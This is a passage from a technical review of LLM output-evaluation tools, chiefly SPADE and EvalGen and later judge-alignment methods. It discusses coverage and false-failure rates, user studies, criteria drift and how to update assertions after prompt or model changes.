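The pipelines had about 75 labelled outputs each on average, ranging from 46 for one that writes negotiation strategies to 106 for one that writes Twitter threads. Nearly half of the outputs were bad. The fashion pipeline, which suggests outfits, had the longest history, with 16 prompt versions and 106 candidate assertions. The code-review pipeline had 8 versions and 44 candidates.

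| Pipeline | Method | Assertions | Coverage | FFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion | individual filter | 67 | 0.971 | 0.878 |
| Fashion | coverage program | 3 | 0.600 | 0.245 |
| Fashion | subsumption program | 40 | 0.620 | 0.224 |
| Code reviews | individual filter | 20 | 1.000 | 0.117 |
| Code reviews | coverage program | 2 | 0.625 | 0.000 |
| Code reviews | subsumption program | 15 | 0.875 | 0.117 |

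The individual filter did worst on the fashion pipeline. Each of the 67 assertions it kept there rejects at most a quarter of the good outputs, but together they reject 88%, which makes the set useless. The filter also exceeded the FFR limit on three other pipelines, with rates between 44% and 67%.

For code reviews, the filter met both limits and caught all 16 bad outputs, while the subsumption program caught 14 at the same FFR. A developer would have good reason to prefer the filter's 20 assertions to the subsumption program's 15, unless the five extra ones were expensive to run. The filter also met both limits on the pipelines for emails, exercise routines, statistics lessons and Twitter threads, with no false failures in three of the four.

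The abstract of the SPADE paper reports that the system reduces the number of assertions by 14% and false failures by 21% compared with simpler baselines. These figures are differences in percentage points between the subsumption program and the individual filter, as the averages over the nine pipelines show:

| Method | Total assertions (of 416) | Mean share selected | Mean coverage | Mean FFR |
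|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual filter | 235 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Coverage program | 18 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| Subsumption program | 168 | 0.42 | 0.93 | 0.10 |

The share of candidates selected falls from 0.56 to 0.42 (14 points), and the mean FFR falls from 0.32 to 0.10 (21 points before rounding). In relative terms, the total number of assertions falls by 29% and the mean FFR by about two thirds. Mean coverage drops by 7 points, which the abstract does not mention. Almost 90% of the reduction in FFR comes from the four pipelines where the filter exceeded the limit.

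The coverage program needed only 18 assertions for all nine pipelines. It tends to stop soon after it reaches α, and its coverage was below 0.7 on five pipelines. But for emails, a single assertion caught all 55 bad outputs and failed none of the 43 good ones by checking for phrases that invite the customer to get in touch, such as "reach out". Bad emails in real use are unlikely to all lack such a phrase, so this sample probably represents only a narrow range of faults. Shankar and colleagues recommend the coverage program only for teams whose labelled outputs cover the faults thoroughly, and say their own samples clearly did not.

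### How well the subsumption step worked

Two of the researchers checked the relations that GPT-4 proposed and found an average precision of 0.82, ranging from 0.68 for negotiation strategies to 0.90 for code reviews. They didn't measure how many true relations GPT-4 missed, because that would have meant labelling up to tens of thousands of pairs per pipeline. It evidently missed some, because the code-review candidates include two versions of an assertion about suggested code improvements, and SPADE may keep both.

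The researchers seem to define "the same thing" rather broadly. They write that five code-review assertions check the same thing, and they print three of them. One checks whether the review is concise, the second whether it is concise and clear, and the third whether it is professional, clear and free of jargon. The second subsumes the first, but a concise review can still be rude or full of jargon. If the researchers were similarly loose when they checked GPT-4's relations, 0.82 is too high.

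A more serious problem is that the reported results are inconsistent. Shankar and colleagues report that, for every pipeline, the selected assertions subsumed all those the subsumption program left out (apparently counting only candidates that had passed the individual filter). If that were true, the selected set would fail every output that the filter's set fails, good or bad, so its coverage and FFR could not be lower than the filter's. But coverage fell from 1 to 0.875 for code reviews and from 0.971 to 0.62 for fashion, where the FFR also fell from 0.878 to 0.224. At least one of the two figures is lower on six of the nine pipelines, so on each of those the program must have left out at least one assertion that the selected ones didn't subsume.

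Shankar and colleagues don't explain this discrepancy. Wrong subsumption relations from GPT-4 could explain it, but the labelled outputs should have ruled those out. If an assertion fails a bad code review that all 15 selected assertions pass, none of the 15 subsumes it. The selected sets still have the coverage and FFR in the table, but the reduction in false failures must come from removing assertions that weren't redundant, some of which also caught bad outputs.

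### The outputs and the labels

SPADE selected assertions and calculated their coverage and FFR on the same labelled outputs. Both of its programs therefore meet the limits whenever a solution exists, so the FFRs staying within τ isn't evidence that they would do so on new outputs. The solver could also choose among an enormous number of subsets, and some will have a low FFR on a particular sample by luck. Coverage and FFR would probably be somewhat worse on new outputs, especially where the measured FFR was just below the limit.

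The samples are small enough for chance to matter even without this bias. With 48 good fashion outputs, a measured FFR of 22% is compatible with a true rate from about 13% to 36%. For the pipeline that teaches statistics, no false failures among 39 good outputs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. The fashion and lecture pipelines also have published rates that the stated sample sizes can't produce. For instance, no whole number of failures among 27 good lecture summaries gives an FFR of 0.528. The rates and the counts probably come from slightly different versions of the data.

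Most of the inputs were synthetic. For six pipelines, the researchers had ChatGPT generate them, such as imaginary software changes, and then reviewed them by hand. For two more, they used public collections of earnings calls and TED talks. They labelled the outputs of these eight pipelines themselves, recording only whether each output followed the prompt. This favours SPADE, because it derives its assertions from the same prompts. The researchers had also used six of the nine pipelines to develop the classes of prompt change that SPADE uses to find criteria.

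On the fashion pipeline, the only one with labels from one of its own developers, the subsumption program had its lowest coverage, 0.62 with 40 assertions. The coverage program reached 0.60 with three. The 37 extra assertions are meant to catch faults that the sample doesn't contain, so testing on the same sample can't show whether they work. A fairer test would remove all the bad outputs with a certain fault, select assertions using the remaining outputs, and count how many of the removed outputs those assertions catch.

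## Testing assertions against a person's grades

SPADE needs labelled outputs before it can choose a set of assertions, and researchers supplied most of the labels in its evaluation. EvalGen collects labels from the developer who will use the assertions, while GPT-4 is still writing them. Shankar and colleagues built EvalGen in 2024 as an extension of ChainForge, an open-source tool for testing prompts.

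### From suggested criteria to a report card

EvalGen starts from one prompt template and a batch of outputs, without any revision history.

1. **Suggest criteria.** GPT-4 reads the template and proposes criteria, each with a description and a recommendation to use code or an LLM judge.
2. **Edit them.** The person rewrites, adds or deletes criteria and can switch any of them between code and a judge. They can also write their own list from scratch, or grade at least five outputs before seeing any suggestions.
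3. **Generate functions.** GPT-4 writes several candidate functions for each criterion. EvalGen runs each function on all the outputs as soon as it is complete, and drops those that crash.
4. **Grade outputs.** Meanwhile, the person views one output at a time, next to the prompt and its data, and marks it good or bad. They can change earlier grades, and stop whenever they like by clicking "I'm Tired". In the version Shankar and colleagues published in October 2024, they can also write down what is wrong with a bad output.
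5. **Choose functions.** For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the candidate that best matches the grades, provided its false failure rate (FFR) is within a limit.
6. **Report the match.** A "report card" gives the coverage and FFR of the whole set and compares each function's verdicts with the person's grades.

The set contains at most one assertion per criterion, so it stays small if the list of criteria is short. SPADE needs an integer program to remove duplicates, whereas in EvalGen the person can delete them in step 2. However, the FFR limit appears to apply to each function separately. If so, false failures can still add up across the set, as they did with SPADE's individual filter.

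### Which output to grade next

People may grade only 10 or 20 outputs, and a random sample that small could contain very few bad ones. EvalGen therefore uses the candidate assertions to estimate which outputs are likely to be bad.

It first calculates each assertion's pass rate, which Shankar and colleagues call its *selectivity*. If an assertion fails most outputs, one more failure provides little information. A failure is more informative if the assertion passes nearly everything else. An output's score is the sum of the pass rates of the assertions that fail it:

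```
score(e) = Σ_f  passrate(f) × (1 − f(e))

f(e) = 1 if output e passes assertion f, and 0 if it fails
```

Suppose 90% of the film notes pass the word limit, 99% pass the check for sensitive attributes, and 40% pass the crude search for the genre's name. A note that fails only the genre search scores 0.40, and one that fails only the sensitive-attribute check scores 0.99. A note that passes all three scores 0.

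The paper's printed formula has f(e) where the one above has 1 − f(e), so it adds up the passes. This must be a mistake, because according to the text, a score of 0 means that no assertion failed the output. With the printed formula, the note that passes everything would score 2.29 and rank as the most suspicious. The mistake exactly reverses the ranking, but it would make little difference to EvalGen's procedure, which alternates between the highest and lowest scores.

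Shankar and colleagues compared this alternating order with random order, highest score first and lowest score first. They ran ten trials of each on two pipelines, with 16 graded outputs per trial. Random sampling gave very uneven results, and the other three generally led to assertions that matched the full set of grades better. Alternating wasn't consistently the best of the three. The researchers chose it hoping for a balanced mix of good and bad outputs.

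This way of sampling helps EvalGen compare candidates but is less suitable for estimating how well the final set will work. It favours outputs that fail at least one assertion, which can inflate both coverage and FFR. The report card also reuses the grades that determined which functions to keep. A developer can get a fair estimate by grading a separate random sample.

### The alignment score

To compare candidates, EvalGen combines coverage and FFR into one number, the *alignment score*. It is the harmonic mean of coverage and 1 − FFR:

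```
alignment = 2 × coverage × (1 − FFR) / (coverage + (1 − FFR))
```

A harmonic mean is low if either of its two values is low, so a function that always returns false and one that always returns true both score 0.

One of the test pipelines writes product descriptions. EvalGen's set for it had a coverage of 0.73 and an FFR of 0.39, so 1 − FFR is 0.61:

```
alignment = 2 × 0.73 × 0.61 / (0.73 + 0.61) = 0.66
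```

The October version of the paper calls this the F1 score, which isn't quite right. F1 combines coverage with precision, the share of failed outputs that are bad, and precision depends on how common bad outputs are. In the earlier example with 20 bad notes in 2,000, the set caught 15 bad notes and wrongly failed 330 good ones. Its alignment is 0.79, but its F1 is only 0.08. A high alignment score therefore doesn't mean that most failed outputs are bad.

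### The comparison with SPADE

Shankar and colleagues tested EvalGen against SPADE on two pipelines that used GPT-3.5 Turbo. The medical pipeline extracts six kinds of information, such as symptoms and new medications, from 84 records of doctor-patient conversations. Its outputs must not contain personal information. The product pipeline writes descriptions of 100 Amazon products from their details and customer reviews. Two of the researchers graded every output and marked 27 medical outputs and 49 product descriptions as bad.

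SPADE received all of these grades, while EvalGen received 16 per pipeline. The FFR limit was 10% at first, but SPADE could not find a set of assertions for the product pipeline until the researchers raised its limit to 40%.

| Pipeline | Tool | Assertions | Bad outputs missed | Coverage | FFR | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | EvalGen | 3 | 18 of 27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| Medical | SPADE | 5 | 18 of 27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
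| Product | EvalGen | 4 | 13 of 49 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Product | SPADE | 9 | 25 of 49 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.54 |

EvalGen did as well as SPADE on the medical pipeline and better on the product pipeline, with fewer assertions and far fewer grades. But a developer couldn't rely on either tool's assertions. Both sets missed two thirds of the bad medical outputs, even though EvalGen's included a judge that checked for personal information, a common fault. The researchers don't explain what it missed. On the product pipeline, both sets wrongly failed about 20 of the 51 good descriptions.

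EvalGen produced fewer assertions because it keeps one function per criterion, and the researchers gave it only three criteria for the medical pipeline and four for the product pipeline. They had also graded the outputs themselves. They report that bad product descriptions often repeated negative reviews or were too long, and two of their four criteria covered these faults. A developer who hadn't studied all 100 descriptions might have chosen less useful criteria.

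Part of EvalGen's advantage may come from using a judge where SPADE used code. To detect negative comments, one of SPADE's functions searched the descriptions for phrases such as "never order" and "disappointed". EvalGen's set had a judge check whether the description was entirely positive. A person can switch a check from code to a judge in EvalGen, but SPADE could also have used a judge, since its functions can call one.

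SPADE probably had no revision history to work with either, since the EvalGen paper prints a single prompt for each pipeline and mentions no earlier versions. SPADE, as Shankar and colleagues designed it, can still run on a single prompt. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether a person's edits to the criteria are more useful than a prompt's history. The October paper fairly describes the comparison as a "sanity check" before the user study.

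### Nine practitioners try EvalGen

The user study involved nine people who had built LLM pipelines for companies or products. Shankar and colleagues recruited them through a Twitter post about the problem of validating validators, so the participants were probably more interested in that problem than most developers.

Each participant received a pipeline that extracted up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from a tweet and described each in a sentence. The prompt included an instruction not to extract hashtags as entities. Participants had 100 tweets and up to 40 minutes to build a set of assertions while thinking aloud. Three participants changed the prompt, including one who switched the task to sentiment analysis.

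Six participants started with GPT-4's suggested criteria, one wrote a criterion first, and two began by grading outputs. They typically deleted some of the suggestions and added one or two criteria of their own. Eight of the nine were pleasantly surprised by how well the suggestions reflected what they wanted. The ninth pointed out that some suggestions, such as a criterion about response time, made no sense for a function that receives one output at a time. Some participants stopped after ten grades, while others continued for up to ten minutes.

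At the end, participants rated the statement "I felt like the assertions aligned with my grades" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The ratings ranged from 1 to 6, with a median of 4. Shankar and colleagues attribute the low ratings mainly to participants' uncertainty about their own criteria, which changed as they graded (criteria drift).

The study didn't compare EvalGen with another tool, so the ratings don't show whether using it was better than working without it. Bai, Muller and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *iRULER* for a writing tool that scores a text on each criterion in a rubric the user can edit, explains the scores and suggests changes. In experiments with 48 people revising texts and 36 people creating rubrics, participants found the tool closer to their own judgement than simpler tools. The result is encouraging for tools that let people inspect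 and edit criteria, but it concerns perceived alignment, which can differ from how often the tool's verdicts match a person's.

Most of EvalGen's participants also checked their assertions in a way that could overlook bad outputs. After viewing the report card, participants ran their assertions on all 100 outputs and inspected a table with a row for each output and a column for each assertion. Only one person went through the rows, which is how to find bad outputs that pass every assertion. The others looked down the columns for outputs that an assertion had failed and checked whether the failure was justified. That method finds false failures, but it would not have found the 18 bad outputs missed in the medical pipeline.

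### Code to read, judges to test

Participants wanted both code functions and judges. They preferred code for checking formats, counts and specific phrases, and judges for what two participants called "fuzzy" criteria. One sometimes preferred a judge because it better tolerates outputs with an unexpected format.

For code, several participants wanted to read the candidates and choose one themselves. "Just showing [me] the [code] will be quicker," one said. Another would read a function of up to about ten lines but would rather look at the results of a longer one. Reading the code seems sensible for a word limit, because a programmer can check a one-line function faster than they can grade 16 outputs.

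Participants found judges harder to trust, partly because they couldn't correct them as easily as code. Three were sceptical about using judges to monitor a pipeline in production. Two suggested adding outputs they had graded to the judge's prompt as examples, which EvalGen did not do.

Grading outputs can also fail to fix an assertion if GPT-4 has misunderstood the criterion. Every participant had a criterion against hashtags, and two received the same function, which searched the output for the # character. One of them accepted "Nike" without the symbol when the tweet contained "#Nike", and the function matched that person's grades. The other didn't want the model to extract Nike from a hashtag at all, so the function passed outputs that this person considered bad. More grading would not have helped, because EvalGen could only choose among candidate functions that all had the same fault.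 The person would have had to rewrite the criterion or the code.

### Why one grade per output is a weak signal

EvalGen collects one grade for each output as a whole to save time. If a person marks an output good, EvalGen treats it as meeting every criterion. A bad grade doesn't identify which criterion the output violated, yet EvalGen counts it in the coverage of every candidate function.

This can lead it to choose the wrong function. Suppose the film developer grades 16 notes, ten good and six bad. One bad note cites the user's ethnicity, and the other five are too long. GPT-4 has written two judges for the criterion about sensitive attributes. Judge A fails notes that mention sensitive attributes, as intended. Judge B fails notes that mention any personal detail, including the user's job or home town. Long notes tend to contain more details, so judge B fails three of the long notes,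 the note about ethnicity and one good note.

| Candidate | Bad notes failed | Good notes failed | Coverage | FFR | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 1 of 6 | 0 of 10 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Judge B | 4 of 6 | 1 of 10 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.77 |

EvalGen would keep judge B, although judge A applies the criterion perfectly. If the developer graded this criterion separately, only one note would count as a violation. Judge A's alignment would then be 1, and judge B's would be 0.85 because it would have wrongly failed 4 of the other 15 notes.

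Four of the nine participants asked for a separate grade on each criterion, and three found it hard to keep all the criteria in mind while giving one overall grade. But with seven criteria, grading each one separately raises the number of verdicts for 16 notes from 16 to 112. *SLR-Eval*, the benchmark for software specifications, has longer lists of criteria, and its reviewers had to give 852 verdicts for 28 responses, about 30 per response.

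If a good grade means that a note meets every criterion, the developer needs separate verdicts only for the six bad notes, which reduces the total to 52. People also don't need to grade criteria that code can check exactly. Five participants doubted their grades on some criteria because a person can't easily judge things like whether a text is under a word limit. In the example, the developer could also leave out the five long notes when comparing the two judges, because the word limit already explains why those notes are bad.

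Overall grades can still help establish how much each quality matters. *JudgeProfile* (2026) keeps a judge's verdicts on individual attributes fixed and fits 87 weights to labels of which response is better. Average accuracy over 17 datasets rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. Excluding one dataset whose labels were especially easy to predict from style, the average gain was 4.0 percentage points. The fitted weights correct how much each attribute counts, but they don't correct any mistakes in the judge's verdicts on those attributes.

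### Later tools grade each judge separately

Several newer tools collect a separate grade for each judge. In LangChain's *Introducing Align Evals*, the developer scores every example on each criterion, then revises the judge's prompt and checks how closely the judge's scores match their own. According to Databricks' *Align LLM judges with human feedback*, the company's open-source tool MLflow also requires each piece of feedback to be labeled with the name of the judge it applies to.

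In *AlignEval*, Yan describes an app in which users mark outputs as pass or fail before they define what the judge should check. *EvalAssist* (2025) reports that users preferred to assess outputs directly for structured tasks but to compare pairs for subjective ones. A developer might therefore find it easier to say which of two film notes is friendlier than to decide whether each is friendly enough, but a true-or-false assertion would still need a cut-off for friendliness.

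Calibration is harder when one judge has to check many requirements at once. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes judges that monitor an educational product and measures how often they raise a flag and how many severe failures they catch. The researchers tried panels of several judges, different models and less strict rubrics, but the judges that had to check a conversation against every instruction in force still raised too many flags. Their task grew with the number and variety of instructions, which is another reason to give each judge a single criterion.

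### Learning from written corrections

Databricks' *MemAlign* uses experts' explanations as well as their grades. For example, if an expert writes that a support reply is correct but too cold, a model turns the comment into a general guideline. MemAlign also stores individual examples, especially those the judge got wrong. For each new output, the judge receives all the guidelines and the most similar stored examples.

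With up to 50 examples, adapting a judge with MemAlign cost about $0.03 and took 40 seconds. Three DSPy methods that automatically rewrite the judge's prompt cost $1 to $5 and took 9 to 85 minutes. MemAlign often exceeded 90% accuracy on examples it had already seen, but this isn't strong evidence because the judge can retrieve the stored answers. On new examples, it did better than the other methods at judging whether answers were correct and about as well on the remaining tasks. Explanations worked slightly better than plain labels with five or fewer examples, and the gap narrowed as more examples were added.

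In *Using MemAlign to Improve Evaluation of Traditional Machine Learning in Genie Code*, Nosov, Martinović and colleagues applied the method to Databricks' own coding assistant. Experts scored 50 machine-learning notebooks from 1 to 3 on up to nine aspects and briefly justified each score. The researchers tested each judge only on notebooks they hadn't used to adapt it. The table gives the average difference between the judge's score and the expert's for the four aspects with the largest initial errors.

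| Aspect | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Model training | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| Use of the trained model | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Handling of missing data | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| Data exploration | 0.41 | 0.54 |

The first three errors fell by 74–89%. Not every aspect applied to every notebook, so some of these results may rest on few cases. The missing-data figures would be consistent with a sample of only 19 notebooks, in which the total error fell from nine points to one. The increase for data exploration could be due to chance. The experts disagreed with one another most on that aspect, so the judge had no consistent standard to learn.

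The judges needed the stored examples. With the guidelines alone, the judge for missing data didn't improve, and the error for experiment logging rose from 0.06 to 0.40. Nosov and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought 50 notebooks would be too few to contain useful matches. The written rules evidently didn't define the cutoff clearly enough for the judge.

### Measuring the improvement

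Many tools report *Cohen's kappa*, which measures agreement beyond chance. It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) used it to assess a judge for an AI facilitator that decides when to speak in group discussions. Twenty people graded 50 of these decisions, and the original judge had a kappa of only 0.29 against the majority view. By studying the disagreements, the researchers realised that people first considered the state of the conversation. After they revised the rubric to reflect this, kappa rose to 0.70.

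The final judge matched an individual person's vote 66% of the time, while two people matched each other 47% of the time. This is possible because the judge approximated the majority view, which individuals often disagree with. However, the researchers appear to have revised and tested the rubric on the same 50 decisions, so agreement on new decisions may be lower.

They also found that when the facilitator learned from a poor judge under the original rubric, it acquired a rule to intervene after a fixed number of turns, which none of the people had endorsed. A developer who rewrites a prompt to pass faulty assertions also risks adding rules that people don't endorse.

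TruLens' *From Judge Scores to Evidence* (2026) revises a judge's rubric on one part of the data, then compares the old and new versions on human labels not used in the revision. This is safer than testing on the same grades used to revise the rubric. *Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) describes Attune, a text-scoring tool in which users build their own validation set as they correct scores.

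Recommendations for the number of grades vary. *AutoMetrics* (2025) needs about 80 to generate measures that correlate with human judgement, while *LLM-Judge ↔ Human Alignment*, part of the documentation for the annotation tool Potato, describes 100 to 200 labels as standard. *AutoMetrics* improved on earlier methods by up to 33.4% in Kendall correlation, which compares how two sets of scores rank the same items. The paper still recommends that experts remove measures that match the grades only by coincidence, like judge B in the example.

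Fifty grades are enough to expose a very poor judge but not to measure a good one precisely. If a judge agrees with a person on 45 of 50 random outputs, its true rate of agreement is plausibly between 79% and 96%. Rare faults are a bigger problem. If one note in 100 cites the user's ethnicity, a random sample of 50 has only about a 40% chance of including such a note. Databricks' *Align judges with humans* recommends that at least 30% of the examples be negative. To reach that share for a rare fault, the developer will have to search for bad notes or write some, and use a separate random sample to estimate the FFR.

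## When criteria change: grading, prompt edits and new models

A set of assertions that matches a developer's grades today may stop matching them after the developer edits the prompt or switches models. Grading outputs can also change what the developer wants. Shankar and colleagues observed this effect in the EvalGen study and called it *criteria drift*. They describe it as a catch-22, because people need criteria to grade outputs, but grading outputs helps them work out what their criteria are.

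### Two forms of drift

Five of the study's nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria to fit the model's outputs.

Adding a criterion in EvalGen was awkward because participants had to finish the current round and start a new one. Two participants had graded outputs first, and one of them said that doing so had turned up "some rules that aren't included in the prompt". Both still refined their criteria when they graded more. Another participant, who had started from GPT-4's suggestions, said the tool should make everyone look at 20 outputs first.

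The clearest reinterpretation involved a criterion that the extracted entities must be proper nouns. Two participants at first marked an output bad if any entity wasn't one. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that *most* entities be proper nouns. The original prompt allows up to three entities, so the two versions give different results only for outputs with two proper nouns and one other entity, such as "Nike", "Serena Williams" and "running shoes".

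Such a change also makes some earlier grades wrong. One of these two participants twice marked an output bad to match previous grades, without believing it was bad. EvalGen would then favour functions that enforce a standard the person no longer held.

Participants disagreed over whether "#Nike" may yield "Nike", a question that the instruction had left open and that they noticed when they saw the outputs. The participant who wanted the model to ignore hashtags altogether settled on this reading only after grading several outputs. Another noticed that some outputs kept the # symbol and others dropped it, and wasn't sure whether dropping it was enough. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this participant said. With the proper nouns, by contrast, the participants already had a clear standard and lowered it.

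### Can criteria be settled before grading?

Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully determine the criteria before judging outputs. People don't foresee every fault, and an instruction can have two readings that nobody notices until an output fits only one of them. The participants also adapted their criteria to one model's behaviour, so a new model could change them again. The researchers therefore doubt that another hour or two of grading would have settled the criteria. They compare this to a court of law, where new cases keep raising questions that earlier ones didn't answer.

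Their evidence supports a weaker conclusion. Nine people used the tool for at most 40 minutes each, on outputs from GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers also gave them the pipeline, so some of the drift may have come from learning a new task. Someone who had run an entity-extraction product for a year would probably have come across the hashtag question already. The study was too short to show whether the changes become less frequent over time.

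Developers can check this for their own pipelines by counting how many criteria they add or change in each batch of 20 graded outputs. They need to keep grading until the count falls to zero and stays there, and can then treat the list as stable until the prompt, the model or the data changes.

### Drift or overfitting?

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) compared the criteria people wrote before and after seeing outputs. Five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay users each wrote criteria for three prompts in nutrition or mathematics teaching. They spent about ten minutes writing criteria from the prompt alone, then read three outputs and spent about 15 minutes adding or revising criteria. Five language models did the same task.

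The number of criteria was similar in both phases, but their subjects changed. Before seeing any outputs, the dietitians wrote no criteria about whether the output was understandable. Afterwards, they wrote an average of 4.2. The average number of criteria asking for follow-up questions to the user fell from 2.6 to 0.6, but the 0.6 counts only criteria that the dietitians added or revised, so they may have kept the earlier ones.

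Some later criteria corrected faults. One dietitian ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling after an output recommended them. Other criteria described something an output already did. After one output opened by calling a product a poor choice, a dietitian required every response to give its verdict "right away". Experts, lay users and models all tended to write criteria about features they had just seen.

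Szymanski and colleagues therefore ask whether criteria drift is partly *overfitting*. In machine learning, a model overfits when it matches its training examples so closely that it does poorly on new ones. People may likewise be fitting their criteria to the outputs they see, and would have written different criteria if they had seen different outputs. The change from "all" to "most" proper nouns fits this explanation well. So does an EvalGen participant's plan to set a length limit by looking for unusual word counts in a batch. That limit would catch a single rambling output, but it would miss the problem if the model always rambles.

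The language models in the study were more prone to this than the people. Their later criteria mostly described what the outputs contained and didn't address what was missing or wrong. One model criterion required an explanation of how refined grains relate to the glycemic index, while a dietitian wanted responses to avoid the term. Another required a breakdown of the next steps in solving an equation, while a teacher wanted the response to stop after the first hint. Szymanski and colleagues warn that criteria written this way could legitimise errors in the outputs. The models dated from 2024 and had only a minimal prompt, so newer ones may do better.

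Szymanski and colleagues recommend asking experts for criteria before they see any outputs, then having them review outputs for errors and omissions. They cite advice that teachers should write a marking scheme before reading students' work, while Shankar and colleagues cite evidence that teachers revise the scheme as they mark. A developer can write criteria first and still revise them later, keeping the original list next to the revised one so that every relaxed criterion is visible. Szymanski and colleagues didn't test which criteria produce more reliable scores, so their recommendation is still untested.

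An experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers would randomly split developers into two groups and show each group a different model's outputs for the same prompt. Both groups would then revise their criteria and grade a common batch from a third model. If grading reveals standards that people already hold, the groups should mostly agree on the common batch. If people fit their criteria to what they see, each group should be more lenient towards the habits of the model it saw first. Szymanski and colleagues showed everyone in a field the same outputs, so their study can't distinguish between the explanations.

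A single developer can do a simpler test. For the proper-noun criterion, they would ask whether they would still accept an output with two proper nouns if a better model could reliably produce three. If not, they loosened "all" to "most" only because of the current model's limits, and they should keep "all" on the list even if many outputs fail it for now.

### Finding out why an assertion is out of date

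An assertion can stop matching a developer's judgement because the developer's standard, the prompt or a model has changed. To tell which, the developer needs to keep old outputs with their inputs, grades, prompt versions and model versions. The table separates the model that writes the outputs from the model that judges them, because a change in each has different signs.

| What changed | Sign | Repair |
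|---|---|---|
| the person's standard | the person grades the same stored output differently than before | rewrite the criterion, regrade the outputs it affects and retest the function |
| the prompt | an edit changes the sentence that the criterion came from | add, tighten, retire or keep the assertion, depending on the edit |
| the pipeline's model | the prompt and inputs are the same, but new outputs get different verdicts while stored outputs keep theirs | keep the criterion and grade some of the new failures; repair the function if they are good and the prompt if they are bad |
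| the judge's model | stored outputs get different verdicts although nobody changed the assertion | compare the judge with the stored grades, then revise its question or go back to the old model |

Suppose the film pipeline switches to a new model, and the genre check's failure rate rises from 5% to 30%. The check still returns the same results on the stored notes, so the new notes must be different. The developer reads ten of the failures and finds that the new model writes "sci-fi" where the old one wrote "science fiction". The notes are fine, so the check needs to be fixed. If the check for sensitive attributes had started failing because notes cited users' ethnicity, that check would be right, and the developer would have to change the prompt or the model.

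A few changed verdicts may be noise, because judges can give different verdicts in identical runs and people don't always give the same output the same grade twice. Drift is more likely to appear as several changes in the same direction on one criterion.

The causes are hardest to separate when a new prompt and a new model are introduced together. Running the old prompt on the new model first would show which change caused the difference. The developer should also save outputs from the old model while it is still available. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, note that OpenAI had already scheduled four of the five models they tested for retirement, although the oldest was less than two years old.

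### Updating the set after a prompt edit

After a prompt edit, a developer can update the assertions in five steps:

1. **Match the delta to the criteria.** For each changed sentence, find the criteria that came from it. This is easy if the list records the source of each criterion, as SPADE's does.
2. **Choose an action.** *Add* an assertion if the edit introduces a new requirement. *Tighten* or loosen one if the edit changes a limit. *Retire* one if the requirement no longer applies, which a deleted sentence alone doesn't establish. *Keep* the assertion if the edit only rewords the instruction.
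3. **Rerun the changed assertions on stored outputs.** List every output whose verdict changes.
4. **Regrade.** Grade those outputs again, along with any that the new assertion fails but the developer had marked good.
5. **Test the new prompt.** Run it on the stored inputs and apply the whole set of assertions to the results.

No study appears to have tested this whole procedure, but *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) recommends regrading stored work for the same reason as in step 3. If the outputs stay the same, any change in their scores must come from the criteria or the judge.

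For example, the fourth version of the film prompt added "not exceeding 100 words" to the request for a concise note. Suppose the developer already had two assertions for the old instruction, a judge that checks whether the note is concise and a function that enforces a 60-word limit GPT-4 had guessed. The developer keeps the judge because the prompt still asks for a concise note. The 60-word limit contradicts the new instruction, so the developer raises it to 100, which loosens the function even though the edit made the prompt stricter.

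The developer has 50 stored notes from the third version. All of the counts below are invented.

| Length of note | Notes | Marked good before | 60-word limit | 100-word limit | Good after regrading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 60 words | 30 | 25 | pass | pass | 25 |
| 61–100 words | 12 | 9 | fail | pass | 11 |
| over 100 words | 8 | 2 | fail | fail | 0 |

The new limit changes the verdict on the 12 notes of 61 to 100 words, so the developer regrades them. The developer had marked three of these bad. Two had seemed too long and are now acceptable, but the third repeats itself and stays bad. The developer also regrades two notes over 100 words that were marked good, and now marks both bad. Both limits fail these two notes, so regrading only the notes whose verdicts changed would miss them. In total, the developer regrades 14 of the 50 notes.

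On the original grades, the 60-word limit had a coverage of 9/14, or 0.64, and a false failure rate (FFR) of 11/36, or 0.31. On the new grades, the 100-word limit has a coverage of 8/14, or 0.57, and an FFR of 0. Coverage is lower because the old limit caught some bad notes partly by accident, including the one that repeats itself, which is now left to the judge.

Mixing a few notes of under 60 words into the regrading is useful because the edit shouldn't affect their grades. If the developer grades several of those differently too, their own standard has changed along with the prompt.

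The procedure needs step 5 because the stored notes can't show how the new prompt behaves. If few of the new notes exceed 100 words, the length check will catch almost nothing, but it still protects against a later model that ignores the limit. The developer also has to rerun the assertions unrelated to length, because a model told to be brief may leave out the connection to the user's interests.

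### Regression after edits and updates

A *regression* is a loss of something that used to work. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) measured how general additions to a prompt affect three tasks, using two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B, and 30 cases per task. The tasks were extracting data as pure JSON, answering questions from supplied text with citations, and following instructions such as producing an exact number of items. The table gives the number of cases that passed every check.

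| Model | Task | Original prompt | Generic rules added | Improved system prompt | Guidance that preserves the format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | JSON extraction | 4 | 22 | 30 | 25 |
| Qwen 2.5 | cited answers | 26 | 9 | 16 | 21 |
| Qwen 2.5 | instructions | 20 | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| Llama 3 | JSON extraction | 0 | 2 | 28 | 29 |
| Llama 3 | cited answers | 19 | 22 | 16 | 16 |
| Llama 3 | instructions | 20 | 20 | 24 | 24 |

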